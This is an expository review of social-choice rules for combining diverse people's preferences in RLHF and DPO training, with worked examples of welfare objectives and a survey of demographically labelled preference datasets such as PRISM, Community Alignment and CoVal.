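# Comparing ways of combining people's preferences in language-model training: evidence from demographically diverse datasets

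## Training one model for people who disagree

Preference aggregation in language-model training combines many people's judgments about which responses are better into the behaviour of a single model. Developers of chat assistants ask people to compare pairs of responses, then adjust the model towards the responses that people prefer. Most readers will agree on whether a summary matches its article, but not on whether the state should tax sugary drinks. A model that gives everyone the same answer therefore needs a way to choose that answer when people disagree. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision, offers several rules for doing so. Developers can pool all the comparisons without regard to who made them, average people's utilities with chosen weights, maximize the utility of the worst-off person or group (max-min), or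 maximize the product of utilities (Nash welfare). Datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment record who made each comparison, so researchers can apply these rules to the same people and check whose preferences the resulting model satisfies.

### From comparisons to a policy

A language model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows a strong base model, Llama 3.1 405B, completing a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then continuing with unrelated dates and decrees. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answers in two sentences and stops. Part of that further training uses human preferences, and the classic way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

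In RLHF, developers start with a language model already tuned on examples of good answers. They then collect preference comparisons, in which a person sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. They use these comparisons to fit a reward model, usually a copy of the same language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for any response. Finally, they train the language model itself, called the policy, which gives each possible response a probability. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

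The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects a choice between two responses to numerical scores. Suppose that response $y$ to prompt $x$ has utility $u_i(x,y)$ for person $i$. The chance that this person prefers $y$ to another response $y'$ is then

$$P_i(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(u_i(x,y) - u_i(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If two outcomes have equal utility, a person has a 50% chance of choosing either one. If one outcome's utility is higher by one unit, the chance of choosing it is 73%, and if it is higher by two units, the chance is 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to all of a person's utilities doesn't change them. We therefore can't determine from comparisons which outcome should count as zero.

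A standard reward model drops the index $i$ and fits one score $r(x,y)$ for everybody. If $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, training minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the dataset, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences. The penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by two units, and 2.13 when it trails by two. Two people who disagree about the same pair pull the gap in opposite directions. If eight in ten annotators prefer the first response, a flexible enough model settles at a gap of about 1.39, the value at which the Bradley-Terry formula returns 0.8.

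This loss does not account for who made each comparison. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying assumption that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicting judgments are noisy readings of one shared truth. When people really do differ, fitting the model combines their preferences, whether or not its designers intended this. The model's scores are also less reliable than they may appear. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls the reward model a proxy and warns that the data do not fully determine it outside the cases they cover.

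The policy then maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. If the policy could take any shape at all, the solution would be

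$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two responses that the starting model finds equally likely, with rewards one unit apart. At $\beta = 1$ the trained policy favours the better one by 73 to 27. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are about 22,000 to one. Halpern and colleagues draw the consequence for disagreement: a small error in how the reward model combined people's judgments can become a large one in what the model says.

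Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take the formula for the best policy and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The term with $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it vanishes when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference. What is left is a score made from the policy's own probabilities: a response scores high if the policy favours it more than the starting model did. Putting this score into the logistic loss gives

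$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

and ordinary gradient descent on the policy can minimize it. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more force where the policy currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. The DPO loss has no place for the annotator either.

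Both routes remain in use. Lambert reports that several studies have since found reinforcement learning slightly better than DPO, but that many developers keep DPO because it is simple. Preference training is also now one of several stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Most popular DPO datasets now contain synthetic comparisons, in which a strong model picks the better response. These comparisons have no human annotator with a country, age or religion, which is one reason research on disagreement relies on a few human datasets.

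### From many utilities to one number

To make the combining explicit, one keeps the index $i$ and learns a utility function for each person or group. A policy's utility to a person is the average utility of the responses it gives:

$$U_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\,[u_i(x,y)].$$

A group's utility $U_g$ is the mean utility of its members. A social welfare function combines the groups' utilities into one number, and the policy is trained to maximize that number.

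An averaged objective takes a weighted mean. With $n$ people in $G$ groups, and $s_g$ for the share of people in group $g$, weighting every person equally gives

$$W_{\text{persons}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i = \sum_{g=1}^{G} s_g U_g,$$

while weighting every group equally, whatever its size, gives

$$W_{\text{groups}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} U_g.$$

The max-min objective looks only at the group that fares worst, and Nash welfare takes a geometric mean of utilities measured from a zero point $d_g$:

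$$W_{\text{min}} = \min_g U_g, \qquad W_{\text{Nash}} = \Big(\prod_{g=1}^{G} (U_g - d_g)\Big)^{1/G}.$$

Each rule has an older argument behind it. A theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 supports the weighted sum, and Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues rely on it in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). It shows that if society's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every member is, then its preferences must take the form of a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. Max-min follows John Rawls, who argued for the arrangement that leaves the worst-off member in the best condition. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) traces Nash welfare to John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, which measures each side's gain from what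 it would have without an agreement. Because the rule multiplies utilities, doubling one group's utility exactly offsets halving another's.

With the zero points set to zero and all utilities positive, the equal-group average, Nash welfare and max-min belong to a single family, the isoelastic welfare functions:

$$W_p = \Big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} U_g^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \quad (p \le 1,\; p \ne 0), \qquad W_0 = \Big(\prod_{g=1}^{G} U_g\Big)^{1/G}.$$

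At $p=1$ this is the plain average, at $p=0$ it is Nash welfare, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Lower values of $p$ give more weight to utility gained by people who have little. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) use this notation in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, write the exponent as $1-\alpha$, so $\alpha=0$ is the average, $\alpha=1$ is Nash welfare and $\alpha=\infty$ is max-min. The same parameter value can therefore correspond to different rules in the two papers. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues note that any welfare function satisfying six standard axioms belongs to this family. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) lists a rule outside the family, the mean utility minus a penalty proportional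 to the variance.

In the ideal case, pooled training ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule, rather than by mean utility. It is therefore not a member of the family, and it differs from the person-weighted average even though it counts every comparison once.

### Four policies, four winners

Suppose group A makes up 80% of the people and group B 20%, and developers must choose among four policies. Utilities run from 0 to 1, with 0 as the baseline for both groups.

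| Policy | Utility to A | Utility to B | Person-weighted average | Equal-group average | Nash product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 | 0.10 | **0.78** | 0.525 | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| W | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.75 | **0.60** | 0.298 | 0.35 |
| Y | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.575 | **0.325** | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.558 | 0.555 | 0.308 | **0.55** |

Each of the four objectives selects a different policy. Moving from X to W lowers group A's utility by 0.10 and raises group B's by 0.25. Weighted by persons, the loss is 0.08 and the gain 0.05, so the person-weighted average is higher under X. With equal group weights, the average is higher under W. Moving from W to Y lowers A's utility by 0.20 and raises B's by 0.15. This reduces the equal-group average but increases Nash welfare, because B's utility rises by 43% while A's falls by 24%. Moving from Y to Z lowers A's utility by 0.09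 and raises B's by 0.05, which is an improvement only under max-min.

With equal group weights, W is chosen as $p$ falls from 1 to about 0.5, then Y until $p$ is a little below −3, and Z at all lower values. X is never chosen. The weights are a separate decision from $p$, though. If Nash welfare multiplies utilities across people instead of groups, A's utility enters the product four times as often as B's, and W is chosen instead of Y.

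The rules may agree on real data. Bakker and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model write consensus statements for small groups of people in the UK who had given their opinions on political questions. The model produced 16 candidates for each question, and a reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each candidate, taking that person's opinion into account. The system then chose the candidate with the highest welfare. In a separate test of different welfare functions, the researchers found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement rating. This is unsurprising if one candidate suits nearly everybody. If W had been better than X, Y and Z for both groups, all four objectives would have picked it.

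### What a comparison of objectives has to fix

The groups must be defined before their preferences can be combined. Zhong and colleagues assume that each comparison is labelled with a party, meaning a person or group whose preferences persist across prompts, and they take the parties and their weights as given. They weight all parties equally and call this a normative choice. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead infer the groups from the comparisons by fitting several reward models at once and sorting the data among them.

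The choice of groups can reverse a result. If group A in the example is split into four groups of 20% each, all with A's utilities, the equal-group average becomes identical to the person-weighted one and picks X. Nash welfare moves from Y to W. Max-min stays at Z as long as the new groups are alike, but real groups are mixed, and splitting one can lower the lowest score or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. Finer groups also contain fewer people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) warns that narrow categories bring sampling uncertainty, so the worst-off group in a table may just be the one with the noisiest estimate.

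Utility needs a unit and a zero, and Bakker and colleagues state that they assume utilities are comparable between people. The Bradley-Terry model supplies a unit, the log-odds of a choice, but it gives people who choose consistently larger utility gaps than people who waver. Averaging these utilities therefore gives consistent people more influence, which may or may not be fair, since wavering can come from indifference or from hurried labelling.

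Wojtowicz and colleagues set zero welfare at the result of a coin toss between two responses. To calculate a person's welfare, they subtract one half from the model's probability of choosing the first response and multiply the result by the utility gap between the two. If a person prefers the first response by two units and the model picks it 90% of the time, the person's welfare is 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8. If the model picks it 20% of the time, welfare is −0.6, and the person would have been better off with a coin toss. Zhong and colleagues instead add a fixed constant that keeps all utilities positive. They note that a different constant may change which policy is best. This problem mainly affects Nash welfare.

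Last, researchers must decide how to measure success. They can report the average score, the worst-group result (the score of the group that the model serves worst), or the share of held-out comparisons that a reward model predicts correctly. In the table above, each policy wins on the measure used to select it, so reporting only one measure largely determines which policy looks best. Scoring only the reward model is also not enough. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model that combines preferences well does not necessarily produce a policy that does.

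A model can also match a population's average while being badly wrong about each group in it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%, and a model that swaps the two rates. Both the model and the population choose A 50% of the time overall, but the model's prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

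## The datasets that record who gave each preference

To weight people equally or protect the worst-off group, researchers need to know who made each comparison, which many public datasets leave out. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic HH, a widely used collection of judgments about helpful and harmless answers, holds 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, 28 of whom made most of the comparisons. The release contains only aggregated preferences, so developers can pool the data but can't tell which annotators the trained model serves worst. *MixDPO* (2026), which tests a variant of DPO, uses Anthropic HH as its relatively homogeneous case because the data carry no subgroup labels. The lack of labels isn't evidence that the annotators agreed, and they may well have disagreed a good deal.

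A few datasets record which annotator gave each judgment. Researchers can use them to compare different rules for combining preferences, depending on who took part, how much each person contributed, and whether several people judged the same prompt.

### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a site for paid online studies, in late 2023. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. For the UK and the US, Kirk and colleagues used samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, which required at least 300 people each. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas that gave each world region a similar number of people. These studies averaged about 27 people at most, too few to treat most countries as separate groups. The census-matched samples were somewhat skewed, and Kirk and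 colleagues could only partly correct this. Zhang and colleagues put the number of balanced UK and US participants at 473. PRISM as a whole leans towards White, Western and educated people, and all participants speak English.

Participants first completed a survey that covered age, gender, education, employment, ethnicity, religion, and countries of birth and residence. They also described their values in their own words, wrote the instructions they would give an AI model, and rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. A pseudonymous ID links this profile to everything the person did later in the study.

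In the second stage, participants were asked to hold six live conversations, with two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about a subject on which people in their community or country disagree. Participants wrote every prompt themselves. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21 and instructed to stay within 50 words, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The top-scoring model then continued the conversation, and on each later turn the participant scored two new answers from that model.

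A slider captures how strongly someone prefers an answer, which a simple choice between answers doesn't. Researchers can also convert scores into rankings, but not the reverse. Kirk and colleagues concede that slider scores are noisier than rankings and harder to compare between people. Averaging the raw scores gives more weight to participants who use more of the slider, even if their preferences are no stronger.

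Of the 1,500 people, 1,396 held a total of 8,011 conversations, with a median of six each. These conversations contain 27,172 turns. A first turn with four answers yields six preference comparisons and a later turn yields one, so PRISM contains at most about 67,000 comparisons, and fewer if ties are excluded. Zhang and colleagues count each turn as one comparison, giving 27,172 in total and a median of 19 per person.

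PRISM participants scored answers to prompts they wrote themselves, and people with different backgrounds wrote about different things. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and people born in the US asked more about abortion than those from any other region. Kirk and colleagues searched for clusters of prompts that different people had phrased almost identically. One cluster, around the question "Does God exist?", contains seven religious and seven irreligious participants. People's preferences still differed within such clusters, but each person had scored freshly generated answers, usually from a different set of models.

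### Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues at Meta built Community Alignment to fill several of these gaps. They hired 3,603 annotators through a commercial data-labelling platform, which paid between \$28 and \$90 an hour depending on country and education. Of these annotators, 1,192 were from India, 703 from Brazil, 672 from the US, 531 from Italy and 505 from France. The February 2026 version contains 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. The data were collected in two waves, in April–May and September–October 2025, and in the second wave the researchers sought out groups that the first had missed. They also ran a separate survey of 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, and those respondents are not among the annotators.

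Each conversation ran for two to four turns, and at every turn the annotator picked the best of four responses. Each pick gives three pairwise comparisons, between the chosen response and each of the others, but doesn't show how the annotator would rank those three. The dataset has roughly 700,000 of these comparisons. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and made 67 picks. Annotators also explained 44% of their picks in writing.

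Annotators started with ready-made prompts and then wrote their own. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, drafted the ready-made prompts, and professionals translated 1,146 English prompts into the other languages. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. That is more than the number of English originals, so the count apparently treats translations of a prompt, or different sets of responses to it, as separate items. Researchers who want to compare Brazilians with Italians on the same question need to match the translations first.

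The shared prompts in Community Alignment cover a narrower range of subjects than PRISM. Zhang and colleagues told the model to avoid politics, health, hate speech, misinformation and civil rights, among other things, so the shared prompts are about subjects such as writing, travel, shopping and careers. For their own prompts, annotators received PRISM's invitation to discuss something important to them, such as religion, family or politics. The most contested topics are therefore likely to appear in prompts that only one person judged.

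The same Llama model wrote all the candidate responses, most of them by negatively correlated sampling. A single instruction asked for several responses "that represent diverse values", so that writing one kind of response made a similar one less likely. On the first turn, this method produced three responses and the fourth was the model's ordinary answer. On later turns, it produced all four. PRISM instead drew its opening answers independently from different models, and this difference affects what a reward model can learn.

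Zhang and colleagues tried to match each country's users of generative AI on age, gender, ethnicity and education, but had trouble recruiting a representative sample. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and 74% were under 35. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software and sometimes needed help by video call. All annotators had to know some English, because the instructions and written explanations were in English, and this probably kept out people with less schooling. Zhang and colleagues then selected a balanced subset of 2,215 people, in which the shares by age, gender and ethnicity are within ten percentage points of the targets in every country. They didn't manage to balance education, and they recorded political orientation without trying to match it. In the US part of the subset, 34% call themselves left-leaning and 15% right-leaning, so left-leaning Americans have more than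 twice the weight of right-leaning ones if each person counts equally.

Zhang and colleagues also removed more than 350 annotators from the sample for failing attention tests or other quality checks. During training, about one task in eleven was an attention test, in which only one response was relevant to the prompt.

### CoVal

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a collection from OpenAI, has more people on each prompt. About 1,000 participants from 19 countries each ranked four responses per prompt, for up to 20 prompts. The prompts are synthetic and deal with matters of value, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. A model generated different points of view on the ideal answer, then wrote responses expressing them. According to OpenAI's account of the original collection, three of the four responses were written this way and the fourth came from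 GPT-4o. After cleaning, 986 prompts remained, each with about 17 participants.

Participants also rated six possible criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own. Hitzig and colleagues use these criteria to explain why people prefer one response to another, but comparing rules depends on the rankings. Each participant ranked the responses twice, once by personal preference and once by what would be best for the world, and could mark any response as unacceptable. Training on the second ranking would aggregate people's views about the common good instead of their own tastes.

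A record on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, shows how much the rules can differ on a single prompt. Fourteen people ranked four answers to a question about whether people should stop eating beef. Answer A sets out environmental, health and cultural considerations and leaves the choice to the individual. B defends the freedom to eat what you like, C defends beef as heritage, and D argues that eating beef is wrong. In the personal rankings, seven people put A first, five put B first, one put C first, and one tied A and B for first.

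Averaging the ranks, with tied answers sharing their places, gives 1.68 for A, 1.75 for B, 2.86 for C and 3.71 for D, so A narrowly wins. Max-min applied to individual people picks C, because one person put A last and another put B last, while C never came last on its own. But the person who put A last also marked all four answers unacceptable, giving the reason "we all deserve good things". If that ranking is dropped as careless, A's worst place becomes third and max-min picks A too. One odd ranking can therefore change the max-min result, though it has little effect on an average over 14 people.

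### Ratings of single responses

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate responses one at a time instead of choosing between them. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific, recorded each person's gender, age, ethnicity, political leaning and country, and aimed for balance on all five. Each person rated one response to each of five prompts on five scales: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias. The study reports 27,375 ratings in total, but only 5,475 of them are on any one scale.

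Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a small model without safety filtering, generated every response. Ali and colleagues chose it so that raters would see a wide range of problematic output. They took the prompts from collections on safety and gender bias, filtered them for gender-related keywords, and had a native speaker check the German translations. The dataset has 1,761 prompt-response pairs, with an average of 3.1 raters each. Because all raters drew from the same pool, differences between groups can't come from groups writing about different subjects. But each rating concerns one response, so anyone training with DPO has to construct the comparisons afterwards, and a lower toxicity rating doesn't mean that the rater would prefer to receive that response.

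### Survey answers and votes on models

GlobalOpinionQA contains no judgments of model responses at all. *APPA* (2026), a study of training methods for groups that keep their data separate, describes it as answers to the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. For each question, the dataset gives the distribution of answers in each country, as Wu and Bodhwani note. One can derive something like a national utility from these shares. Let $p_c(a)$ be the share of people in country $c$ who chose answer $a$. If the Bradley-Terry model extends to questions with several options, then

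$$u_c(a) - u_c(b) = \log \frac{p_c(a)}{p_c(b)}.$$

If 60% of a country's respondents chose the first answer and 20% the second, that country's utility gap between the two would be $\log 3$, or about 1.10. Disagreement within the country then looks like one person choosing inconsistently, as in pooled training. With only national shares, researchers also can't follow one respondent across questions.

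People may also hold an opinion without wanting an assistant to voice it. For example, someone who opposes immigration may still prefer a neutral answer about it. Zhang and colleagues found that two dimensions of values that distinguish countries in the World Values Survey did not distinguish them when people chose between everyday chatbot responses, although people within each country differed widely.

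*PLURAL* (2026) tries to bridge this gap with a value-alignment dataset drawn from the Integrated Values Survey. A classifier identified participants' countries 89% of the time from their original survey answers and 78% of the time from representations based on PLURAL, compared with 20% by guessing, so those representations lost some of the national signal. In a further check, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compared responses and chose the one more typical of values commonly held in their country. Their choices reflect what they believe about their compatriots, which may differ from what they themselves want from an assistant.

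HUMAINE, by contrast, gathers votes on whole models at a much larger scale. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), 23,404 people in the UK and the US evaluated 28 models, with recruitment stratified by country, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a later version with 174,000 votes on 33 models. The data for each vote include the two models, the winner and the voter's demographic details. The vote counts for four ethnic groups range from 1,392 to 14,266.

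### Why shared prompts matter

Suppose two groups have identical tastes. Both prefer the more cautious response 80% of the time on political prompts and 40% of the time on cooking prompts. If three quarters of the first group's prompts are political, its members choose the cautious response 70% of the time. If a quarter of the second group's prompts are political, its members choose it 50% of the time. The gap of 20 percentage points comes entirely from the difference in topics. In PRISM, researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people who wrote about similar topics, or by training a reward model for each group and scoring every group on the same prompts. The second approach relies on the reward models to predict people's preferences on prompts they never saw.

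Shared prompts remove the problem only if every prompt has at least one rater from each group. If annotators receive prompts at random, a group that makes up 20% of them will be missing from about 11% of prompts with ten raters each. The share is about 51% with three raters, as is typical in the data of Ali and colleagues, and about 2% with the 17 people per prompt in CoVal. Ten raters include two members of such a group on average, which is too few to tell a minority view from one person's mood. Researchers therefore still have to combine evidence across many prompts to estimate a group's utility.

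Pooled training weights every comparison equally, so the busiest Community Alignment annotator, with 249 conversations, has nearly ten times the influence of the median one. Researchers can correct this by giving each annotator the same total weight. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a population's preferences are a weighted average of its groups' preferences only when the groups don't overlap and together include everyone. Countries meet this condition, but a list of women, Indians and people under 35 doesn't, and an equal-group average over that list counts an Indian woman under 35 three times.

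| Dataset | People | Each person's contribution | Several people on the same prompt? | Comparisons of objectives it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Median of 6 conversations, with slider scores | Only where people happened to write near-identical prompts | All four rules across regions or other large groups, if group reward models carry over to prompts that the group didn't write |
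| Community Alignment | 3,603 in five countries | Median of 26 conversations, picking one response in four | At least 10 people on 2,582 prompts | All four rules for people or large groups, with a check on shared everyday prompts; comparisons across countries need matched translations |
| CoVal | About 1,000 from 19 countries | Rankings of four responses for 5 to 20 prompts | About 17 per prompt | All four rules on the same responses, once a model turns ranks into utilities; one person's ranking can decide max-min |
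| Ratings by Ali and colleagues | 1,095 in the US and Germany | Five responses, each on five scales | 3.1 per response on average | Pooling against averaging across large groups, on gender-related prompts; too few raters for a worst-group result on single prompts |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Survey respondents, reported by country | Answers to opinion questions | Yes, as national shares | Averaging, max-min and Nash welfare across countries, for matching survey answers; nothing at the level of persons |
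| HUMAINE | 23,404 in the UK and US | Votes between models | About 330 votes per pair of models on average in the later version | Rules for choosing among finished models, by demographic group |

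## How far groups disagree and whether their preferences can be learned

Different objectives can produce different models only if people want different things. Preference datasets contain many conflicting judgments, but two annotators may disagree because they belong to different groups, because their personal tastes differ, or because one of them chose the wrong response by mistake.

### Separating groups, people and noise

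Suppose that person $i$, who belongs to group $g$, scores a response on occasion $t$. One can write the score as

$$s_{i,t} = m + a_g + b_i + e_{i,t},$$

where $m$ is the average over everybody, $a_g$ is the distance of the group's average from $m$, $b_i$ is the person's distance from their group, and $e_{i,t}$ is whatever would have come out differently on another day. If these parts are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the scores.

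An objective based on group utilities can depend only on $a_g$, while one based on individual utilities also depends on $b_i$. Ideally, no objective would depend on $e_{i,t}$. Researchers estimate $a_g$ by comparing group averages on the same responses. To estimate $b_i$, they need several members of a group to rate the same response, and to estimate $e_{i,t}$, they need the same person to rate it twice, which hardly any dataset offers. If 60% of a group choose the first of two answers, 60% of its members may always prefer that answer, or every member may choose it 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model fits a utility gap of 0.41 in both cases.

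Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases in PRISM where, by chance, at least two people had scored exactly the same response to the same prompt. The highest and lowest scores in each case differed by an average of 35.4 points on the 100-point slider. Eight people rated "Hello! How can I assist you today?", with scores from 21 to 100. Three people scored the one-word answer "yes" to "Does God exist?" at 71, 17 and 17. In another 44 cases, two or more models returned identical text to one participant, who therefore scored it more than once. Those scores differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median of one point.

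Half the mean squared difference between two scores estimates their variance. If every case is treated as a pair, the estimate is about 1,130 for scores from different people and 60 for scores from the same person, so individuals' inconsistency would account for roughly 5% of the variance. That is probably an underestimate, because participants mostly saw the identical answers side by side and could match the sliders. Their consistency is weak evidence that they would give the same score a week later.

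The 35-point gap between people should also be interpreted with care, because with the numbers of raters in these 40 cases, people who placed the slider at random would have differed by about 42 points. Some of the gap may come from how people use the scale. One participant might score everything in the seventies and another everything below twenty, either because the second person marks harshly or because the models serve that person badly. Kirk and colleagues concede that PRISM can't separate these explanations. Rescaling each person's scores to a common mean removes the effect of harsh marking, but it also removes any real dissatisfaction.

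### Topics and model ratings in PRISM

To see whether different people start different conversations, Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics by meaning, leaving about a third unsorted. For each topic, they estimated how the chance of raising it varies with age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth, controlling for whether the participant had chosen an open, a value-related or a controversial conversation. Of the 638 demographic coefficients, 73 (11.4%) were significant at the 99% level, compared with about six expected by chance.

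The effects are real but small. On average, the regressions explain 3% of the variance in topic choice, including the effect of conversation type. The figure ranges from 0.8% for AI and machine learning to 11% for managing relationships.

Participants from different countries do raise some topics at different rates. Among prompts sorted into topics, immigration accounts for 4.4% of those by UK-born participants and 0.8% of those by US-born participants, while abortion accounts for 1.3% in the UK and 5.4% in the US. It's often unclear which demographic trait explains a difference. Participants from the Middle East were much more likely to raise the Israel-Palestine conflict, but 94% of them came from Israel and 57% identified as Jewish, so their country, religion and ethnicity largely coincide.

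Groups also have a lot in common. Kirk and colleagues found 273 small clusters of closely worded prompts by different people, and 84% of these were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw of the same size. The exceptions were mostly about local politics. White participants in the US dominated the largest cluster on gun laws, and white participants in the UK dominated the clusters on Brexit and Scottish independence.

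Kirk and colleagues limited the effect of context on model ratings by using only opening prompts from 1,246 participants who had held equal numbers of each conversation type. They ranked the 21 models with Pairwise Rank Centrality, which is based on a random walk between models. Each step draws a random challenger to the current model. The walk moves to the challenger with a probability equal to the share of their encounters that the challenger won, and otherwise stays put. A model's score is the fraction of time the walk spends there over many steps.

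The rankings varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, Llama 2 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. The three weakest models never moved more than one place. Many models in the middle of the table beat one another roughly half the time, so chance or a slight difference in taste can shift a model several places. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models had broadly similar scores, and several regions have only slightly more participants than that. Performance also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial prompts and poorly on open ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

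Small samples can exaggerate the differences between men and women within a topic. On managing relationships, the largest topic, between 81 and 173 people rated each model. Men's and women's average scores for a model differed by 5 points on average, and women gave the higher score to 18 of the 21 models. On the weather, between 6 and 25 people rated each model, and the average difference was 17 points, with a maximum of 40. Men and women are unlikely to disagree three times as much about the weather as about relationships, so the small samples probably explain much of the larger gap. With enough raters on a single topic, the gap between men and women is modest but fairly consistent.

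Individuals disagree much more than groups do. In the census-matched US sample, when the most popular model's answer was among the four opening answers, participants chose it 45% of the time and preferred one of the other three the rest of the time. If people had been indifferent, they would have chosen it 25% of the time.

### Values within and between countries

Zhang and colleagues commissioned a YouGov survey of 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with national samples representative by age, gender, education and region. Each respondent saw 20 everyday prompts in a local language, on subjects such as travel or help with writing, and picked one of four responses to each. All the prompts came from the same set of 60, so, unlike in PRISM, differences in taste aren't mixed up with differences in topic.

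Zhang and colleagues designed the response options to expose differences in values. Each prompt had one balanced response, two at opposite ends of a value dimension, and the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Most prompts concerned the two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. The remaining 30% of prompts contrasted individual with collective values, or progressive with traditional gender roles.

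A choice at the secular-rational or self-expression end counted as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice as 0. Each respondent's score on a dimension is the average over their choices, excluding prompts on which they picked the Llama default. In all five countries, scores cluster around the balanced middle, and a substantial share of people falls into each of the four combinations of values. People are divided more within countries than between them. A country-level utility would average the preferences of religious and secular Brazilians, and a rule that protects the worst-off country would do nothing for whichever group is the minority in Brazil.

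Some of this spread is noise. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of prompts, each respondent saw about seven on each. A person with no leaning who picked at random among the three written responses would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a few people would look traditional or secular by chance. The survey measures disagreement among people well, but it can't measure how firmly any one person holds a preference.

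Zhang and colleagues also gave the prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to place each answer on the same dimensions. In English, nearly all the models' answers fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side, in a region that covers only 41% of the respondents' scores. People therefore disagree over a wider range than the models' ordinary answers cover, and annotators who see only those answers cannot show a preference for anything else.

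### How much a demographic label explains

One reading of these findings is that demographic groups are the wrong unit of analysis. Gender, age, religion and region together explain very little of what people talk about, each country contains the whole range of values, and people in the same group can give opposite scores to the same greeting. On this reading, grouping people by nationality would mostly capture noise.

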